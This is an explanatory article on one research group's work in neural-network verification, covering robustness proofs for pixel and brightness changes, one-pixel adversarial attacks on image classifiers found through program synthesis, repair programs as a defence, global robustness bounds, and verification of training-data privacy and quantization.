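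The bound was much more useful inside CoVerD because the sets there have at most 200 pixels. With top-t, GPUPoly could verify robustness for larger sets, so CoVerD needed fewer of them. On the hardest benchmark for each network, total running time fell by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These tests used eight graphics processors and a limit of five hours per image. The new version was slower only in some cases where both versions finished within minutes.

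### One-pixel attacks written by a program

Drachsler-Cohen also works on attacks against neural networks with her doctoral student Tom Yuviler. Yuviler says they do this research to better understand the networks' weaknesses, so that people can detect and mitigate them.

The 2017 attack used differential evolution, a search that combines candidate changes from a population into new ones and keeps the better ones. It doesn't need access to the network's weights, but each candidate requires one query, meaning one run of the network. One-pixel attacks of this kind need very many queries, but an attacker can make only a few thousand in many practical settings.

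Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, reduced the number of queries to the classifier by having a computer write the attack. They began with a program sketch, a program with some parts left blank. The fixed part tries one pixel change after another. The computer fills the blanks with conditions on the image's pixels and the classifier's output that determine which pixel the program tries next. For instance, a condition might test whether the last change lowered the score of the right class. If it did, a nearby pixel could be worth trying soon.

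Their tool, OPPSLA, uses a set of training images to fill in the blanks for a given classifier. It searches randomly for a program that needs fewer queries. The search is modelled on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which makes a small random change to the current candidate, usually keeps improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, OPPSLA's programs achieved a state-of-the-art success rate, often with about a tenth of the queries that existing attacks needed. A program written for one classifier also worked on others, whereas earlier one-pixel attacks started from scratch for every classifier and image. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen extended the method to attacks that change several pixels but as few as possible.

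A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. An attack that stops after a few thousand queries leaves nearly all of them untried.

Calzone can settle such cases. On the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, it found that 61 of the 70 correctly classified images were robust to every one-pixel change. The other nine therefore have adversarial examples, even if a particular attack fails to find them.

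### Repair programs: a defence without a proof

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen later used program synthesis for defence. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, insert a short program into a network that someone has already trained. The early layers of an image classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, and the later layers use the features to choose a class. The repair program sits between the two parts and overwrites a few features. One program for a CIFAR-10 classifier has three instructions:

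- feature 3 = feature 100 + 3.267
- feature 136 = feature 2 / feature 51
- feature 121 = −3.761

This can help because attacks tend to change a few features strongly, and many features carry overlapping information. In one classifier, feature 4 was among the ten features that an attack changed most, and it had a strong negative correlation with feature 8, which the attack affected less. Replacing feature 4 with a negative multiple of feature 8 could therefore weaken the attack with little effect on the classifier.

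The difficulty is choosing which features to overwrite. With 100 features and ten instructions, there are over 10^13 possible choices, and testing one program for each at a millisecond apiece would take more than 300 years. The search tool, DefEnSyn, starts with one-instruction programs to find which features tend to be useful, then uses those findings to sample longer programs. It produces a set of programs, and the defended network picks one at random for each input, so the defense keeps changing as an attacker sends queries.

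Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. On ImageNet classifiers, robust accuracy rose by 71% for attacks that change every pixel slightly, by 44% for few-pixel attacks, and by 15% for attacks that limit the overall (L2) size of the change. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about 1%. Finding the programs took a few hours, compared with several days for adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples.

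These figures come with no guarantee for any image. DefEnSyn searches for programs that do well on a given set of images against a given attack, and another attack might succeed where that one failed. The tests also assumed that the attacker could query the network but not see its internals. Provable repair methods exist, but they require the repaired network to be correct on every input in the given set, which Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen say becomes infeasible beyond a few hundred inputs.

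### Verifying similar images together

Exact proofs also take a long time when a designer wants them for a whole test set. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) reduce this time by verifying small groups of images together, for perturbations that let every pixel change slightly. Their verifier, BaVerLy, groups images that activate similar neurons, analyses each image separately up to a middle layer, and then analyses the group jointly. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy removes one suspect image, checks it alone and continues with the rest. It was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the images one by one, and in the best case it cut the total time from 24 hours to 6. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that designers use such test sets to estimate robustness over all inputs, but that the proofs guarantee nothing about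 images outside the set.

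## 2022 to 2026: from changes to one image to guarantees for every input

Unlike a few-pixel attack, which changes a handful of pixels by any amount, brightening a photograph changes every pixel by the same amount. Drachsler-Cohen and Anan Kabaha, also at the Technion, began with changes like brightening, then moved on to proofs that cover all possible images.

### Splitting a range of brightness into provable pieces

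Brightness, contrast and hue are semantic features, which people can see change but which shouldn't affect what the picture shows. Changing one of them changes the pixels together. For example, brightening the toy image (0.60, 0.40) raises both pixels equally, so L − R stays at 0.20. A box around the brightened images also contains images in which only one pixel has changed, so verifiers designed for boxes raise many false alarms.

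The usual remedy is to cut the range of brightness into short pieces and prove each one separately, since a short piece needs only a small box. The right length is hard to choose. Uniform splitting uses equal pieces, which may be needlessly short. Branch and bound tries the whole range first and splits a piece whenever its proof fails, so it wastes time on pieces that are too long.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, presented VeeP, which predicts a good length for the next piece from the results so far. They define the velocity of a proof as the length proved divided by the time taken. For a piece of length d, they found that it roughly follows

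velocity = α × d × exp(−β × d)

where α and β depend on the network and the part of the range. Longer pieces cover more ground at first, but beyond d = 1/β the proof time grows faster than the length. VeeP also estimates how long a piece can be before the proof fails. It then chooses the length with the highest predicted velocity below that limit. It stops when it has covered the target range or when a proof fails even for a piece of a set minimum length.

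With a 90-minute limit, VeeP certified on average at least 96% of the widest certifiable range in 29 minutes. Branch and bound reached 74% in 54 minutes, and uniform splitting reached 73% in 62 minutes. The tests covered brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, on networks that included AlexNet, a classifier for ImageNet photographs. Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as uniform splitting.

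### From one image to all images

Each of these proofs covers only variations of one known image, however wide the certified range. Even proofs for every image in a test set will probably not cover a user's next photograph, because it would have to lie within the proved distance of a tested image.

No useful classifier can meet the most obvious requirement, that no permitted change alters the answer for any image. In the toy example, the answer switches from "edge" to "bright" when both pixels have risen by about 0.067, so two almost identical images on either side of that point get different answers. Every classifier that uses more than one class has a boundary like this, and a permitted change can always move images close to the boundary across it.

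Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, require robustness only where the classifier is confident enough. They define class confidence as the score of a class minus the highest score of any other class. The minimal globally robust bound is the lowest class confidence such that, for any image classified with at least that confidence, no permitted change alters the classifier's answer.

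Suppose a classifier gives an image the scores 7.0, 4.5 and 1.0. Its confidence in the first class is 7.0 − 4.5 = 2.5. If the bound for that class is 2.0, the guarantee covers this image. If the bound is 3.0, it doesn't, although the image may still be robust.

The toy classifier is small enough for its bound to be calculated by hand. Suppose each pixel can change by up to 0.05. Where both neurons are active, the confidence in "edge" is 1.5 − 0.5L − 2.5R, so the worst change reduces it by (0.5 + 2.5) × 0.05 = 0.15. It cannot fall faster anywhere else. The image (0.75, 0.39) has a confidence of exactly 0.15, and brightening both pixels by 0.05 reduces this to 0, so the bound is just above 0.15. It covers the original image (0.60, 0.40), whose confidence is 0.20, but not (0.65, 0.45), whose confidence is 0.05. Brightening both pixels of that second image by 0.05 changes its classification to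 "bright".

### How VHAGaR finds the bound

A solver cannot directly handle a condition on infinitely many images, but it can search for one image that violates the condition. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, therefore looks for the highest confidence at which some permitted change still alters the answer. The minimal globally robust bound exceeds that confidence by the smallest difference the computer can represent.

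VHAGaR encodes this search as a mixed-integer program containing two copies of the network, one for the original image and one for the changed image. In each copy, every ReLU neuron has a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active. For a network with n ReLU neurons, there are up to 2^(2n) combinations of these values, compared with 2^n in local verification.

The solver usually gives useful results even if the user stops it early. Each time it finds an image and a change that alters the classifier's answer, the image's confidence becomes a lower bound on the confidence above which the classifier is robust. The solver also keeps reducing an upper bound, above which it has ruled out any such case. When it stops early, robustness remains unsettled only for confidences between the two bounds.

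VHAGaR narrows this gap faster with two additions. The first is a set of dependencies between the copies. If the perturbation blackens one pixel, all other pixels are the same in both copies, and so is any first-layer neuron that doesn't receive the blackened pixel. The solver then needs one yes-or-no variable for that neuron instead of two. For a neuron that does receive the pixel, the sign of the weight determines the direction in which its value can move. These relations often extend to later layers.

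VHAGaR also runs a hyper-adversarial attack. An ordinary attack searches for a harmful change to a given image, while this one adjusts both the images and the changes. It looks for an image that the network classifies with high confidence but that a permitted change can still push into another class. It starts from up to 10,000 images with widely varying confidences, taken from a dataset and random noise. The best result gives the solver an early lower bound. If a neuron has the same state, active or inactive, for more than 95% of the successful images, the solver also receives that state as a hint.

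Together, the dependencies and the attack made VHAGaR 78.6 times as fast as the mixed-integer program alone. Most of the gain came from the dependencies, since leaving out only the attack made VHAGaR just 1.7 times slower.

### What the bounds show about real images

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested six networks, with 20 to 2,077 neurons, that classify images of handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. The perturbations included changes to brightness and contrast, blackened squares, shifts, rotation by a fixed angle, and small changes to every pixel. They compared VHAGaR with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, allowing three hours for each pair of an original class and a wrong class.

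The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 points of class confidence for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. Marabou's average upper bound was higher than the network's maximum confidence in every reported test, so that bound gave no guarantee for any image. VHAGaR was 130.6 times as fast as Marabou.

A designer can use the bounds to see which mistakes are easy to cause. In one network that classifies digits, blackening a 5 × 5 square near the centre of the image could not change a 5 to a 4 if the network's confidence in the 5 was above 2. The same guarantee for a 0 required a confidence above 13.

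A bound is of little use if real images don't reach it. On a digit network with 550 neurons, the most confident dataset images reached on average 30% of the maximum possible confidence.

| Change to the image | Bound, as a share of the maximum confidence | Covers any typical dataset images? |
|---|---|---|
| Blackening a 5 × 5 square in the corner | 9% | yes, those from 9% to 30% |
| Brightening by up to 0.1 | at most 22% | yes, those from 22% to 30% |
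| Blackening a 9 × 9 square near the centre | 36% | no |
| Shifting by one to three pixels in each direction | 93% | no |

Across all tests, the upper bound averaged 0.9 times the highest confidence in the dataset, or 0.69 times without shifts and rotations. So the guarantee typically covers only the images that the network classifies most confidently.

Part of the reason is that "every image" includes meaningless noise. In the test with shifts, trying the changes on 70,000 dataset images produced failures only up to 19% of the maximum confidence, far below 93%. The images that produce the higher figure lie well outside the dataset's range of confidence and may not look like anything. The guarantee still holds for real photographs, but including these images can make the bound much higher than real photographs require. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that they could restrict the property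 to meaningful images given a formal definition of them, but that such a definition is generally not possible.

As with local robustness, the guarantee doesn't make the answers correct: a low bound also preserves confident mistakes.

The networks are also far smaller than those that local verifiers such as DeepZ can handle, though Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that their networks were about ten times as large as those Reluplex had analysed.

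### Other global verifiers in 2026

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) write in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that existing global verifiers handle at most tens of neurons. They are referring to a tool that Athavale and other researchers published in 2024 and tested on networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. VHAGaR had already handled far larger networks that year, but the 2026 paper does not include it in its comparison.

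Their own tool, TwoSafe, uses zonotopes, as AI2 did, but tracks two nearby inputs together. If an input ranges from 0 to 1 and the permitted change is 0.1, TwoSafe writes the two versions as

- x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b
- y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term a lets both versions move across the whole range, while b and c keep them within 0.1 of each other. TwoSafe also carries a separate zonotope for the difference between x and y through the network, which gives much tighter limits than subtracting two independent results.

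Athavale and colleagues measure confidence as a probability calculated from the scores. A probability above 0.9 means a lead of more than ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, so the two definitions of confidence are closely related. They also propose a weaker property, which a network violates only if it is confident both before and after the change. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 95%, and a small change makes it answer "cat" with 60%. If the user rejects every answer below 80%, this mistake does no harm, and the weaker property permits it.

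TwoSafe proved global robustness on a network with 500 ReLU neurons that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings. For changes of up to 0.01 to inputs that range from −1 to 1, it could prove the original property only at a threshold of 0.99, but it also proved the weaker property at 0.9. Either property holds trivially if no input reaches the threshold. Athavale and colleagues found inputs that reached it for all their benchmarks except the collision-avoidance network.

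*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which handles larger networks, with 305 to 9,518 neurons. SABRE proves a limit on how much an output can change, not whether the class changes. If no score can change by more than d, the class cannot change when its score leads every other score by more than 2d. This test can be far too cautious, because the largest changes to two scores need not occur together. For image networks, SABRE also considers only images whose pixels each differ by at most 12/256 from those of a chosen image.

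| Verifier | Largest network | Inputs covered | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHAGaR | 2,077 neurons | all images of the given size | confident answers keep their class |
| TwoSafe | 500 ReLU neurons | the full input range, or a large part of it | the same, or the weaker version |
| SABRE | 9,518 neurons | for images, a small box around one image | an output changes by at most a set amount |

Even within its small boxes, SABRE left most problems on a CIFAR-10 network unsolved. An existing approximate verifier solved 10 of the 158 problems, and SABRE solved another 23. Global verification remains much harder than local verification, and the results on larger networks answer a narrower question.

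### Privacy: training again without one person

Drachsler-Cohen's privacy work compares several networks' outputs for the same input, whereas robustness compares one network's outputs for two inputs. Technion's *Publications* lists an earlier privacy paper, DP-Finder (2018), which she wrote with Benjamin Bichsel and three others, on using sampling and optimisation to find violations of differential privacy.

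Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Training methods achieve this by adding random noise, which makes the network less accurate. The aim is to prevent attacks such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Such attacks can work even if the attacker sees only the network's answers, not its scores.

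In *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023) set out a requirement that needs no noise. The network trained on everyone's records must give the same answer to a query as every network trained in the same way with one person's record left out. The answer then doesn't reveal whether any one person took part. With 10,000 records, this means comparing 10,001 networks.

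Their verifier, Sphynx, encloses all of them in one hyper-network, in which each weight is an interval instead of a number. If a weight is 0.50 in the original network and lies between 0.48 and 0.53 in the others, its interval runs from 0.48 to 0.53. Sphynx then checks that every network within these intervals gives the same answer throughout a chosen neighbourhood of inputs. The intervals also include networks that no training run would produce, so, as with AI2's shapes, a proof can fail even when the property holds.

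To save time, Sphynx trains only about 7% of the networks and predicts the intervals from their weights. The predicted hyper-network contains an unseen network with a probability of at least 0.9, so the result is not certain. In tests on census, banking and credit records, Sphynx's verification accuracy was 93%. Sphynx doesn't change the classifier, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Reshef and colleagues used Sphynx to check safety against membership attacks that use only labels, but the result covers only the neighbourhoods checked.

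*Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers via iDP Verification* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) introduced LUCID, which extends the idea to all inputs. LUCID uses individual differential privacy, which protects the people in a given dataset rather than in every possible dataset. For each class, it calculates a confidence above which leaving any one person out of the dataset cannot change the network's answer. LUCID returns the network's normal answer when the confidence is above this bound. Otherwise, it chooses the answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the required level of privacy.

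Suppose the bound is 0.05. Scores of 0.60 and 0.40 give a confidence of 0.20, so the user receives the normal answer. Scores of 0.52 and 0.48 give only 0.04, so LUCID adds noise.

The calculation covers the original network and every network trained without one record, usually several thousand networks. LUCID groups them into hyper-networks. When a group's intervals are too wide, LUCID splits it into clusters of more similar networks, which removes the error from enclosing many different networks together.

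Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested LUCID on four sensitive datasets. For perfect individual privacy, where removing one person doesn't change the probabilities of the answers, accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. For weaker privacy levels it fell by 1.2%, compared with 12.7% for two existing methods that add noise during training. Those methods provide a broader guarantee, however, because they protect any training set. LUCID's guarantee holds whatever membership attack is used, as long as the attacker sees only labels, but it doesn't protect against someone who obtains the network itself.

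### Small repairs after training

A similar problem arises when engineers quantize a network, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and computation, because the rounding can change some answers. In another 2025 paper listed by the Technion, *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen aim to guarantee the answers of the original network.

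In her Oxford talk abstract, Drachsler-Cohen proposes a single approach to robustness, privacy and quantization, which is to verify global properties and use the results to guide repairs that change a trained network's predictions as little as possible. LUCID shows how this can work by leaving confident answers alone and changing only those the proof does not protect. Such a repair comes with a guarantee for all inputs, unlike the repair programs described earlier, whose benefits she and Yuviler measured against particular attacks. In the same abstract, she says that combining such guarantees with high accuracy is still an open challenge.
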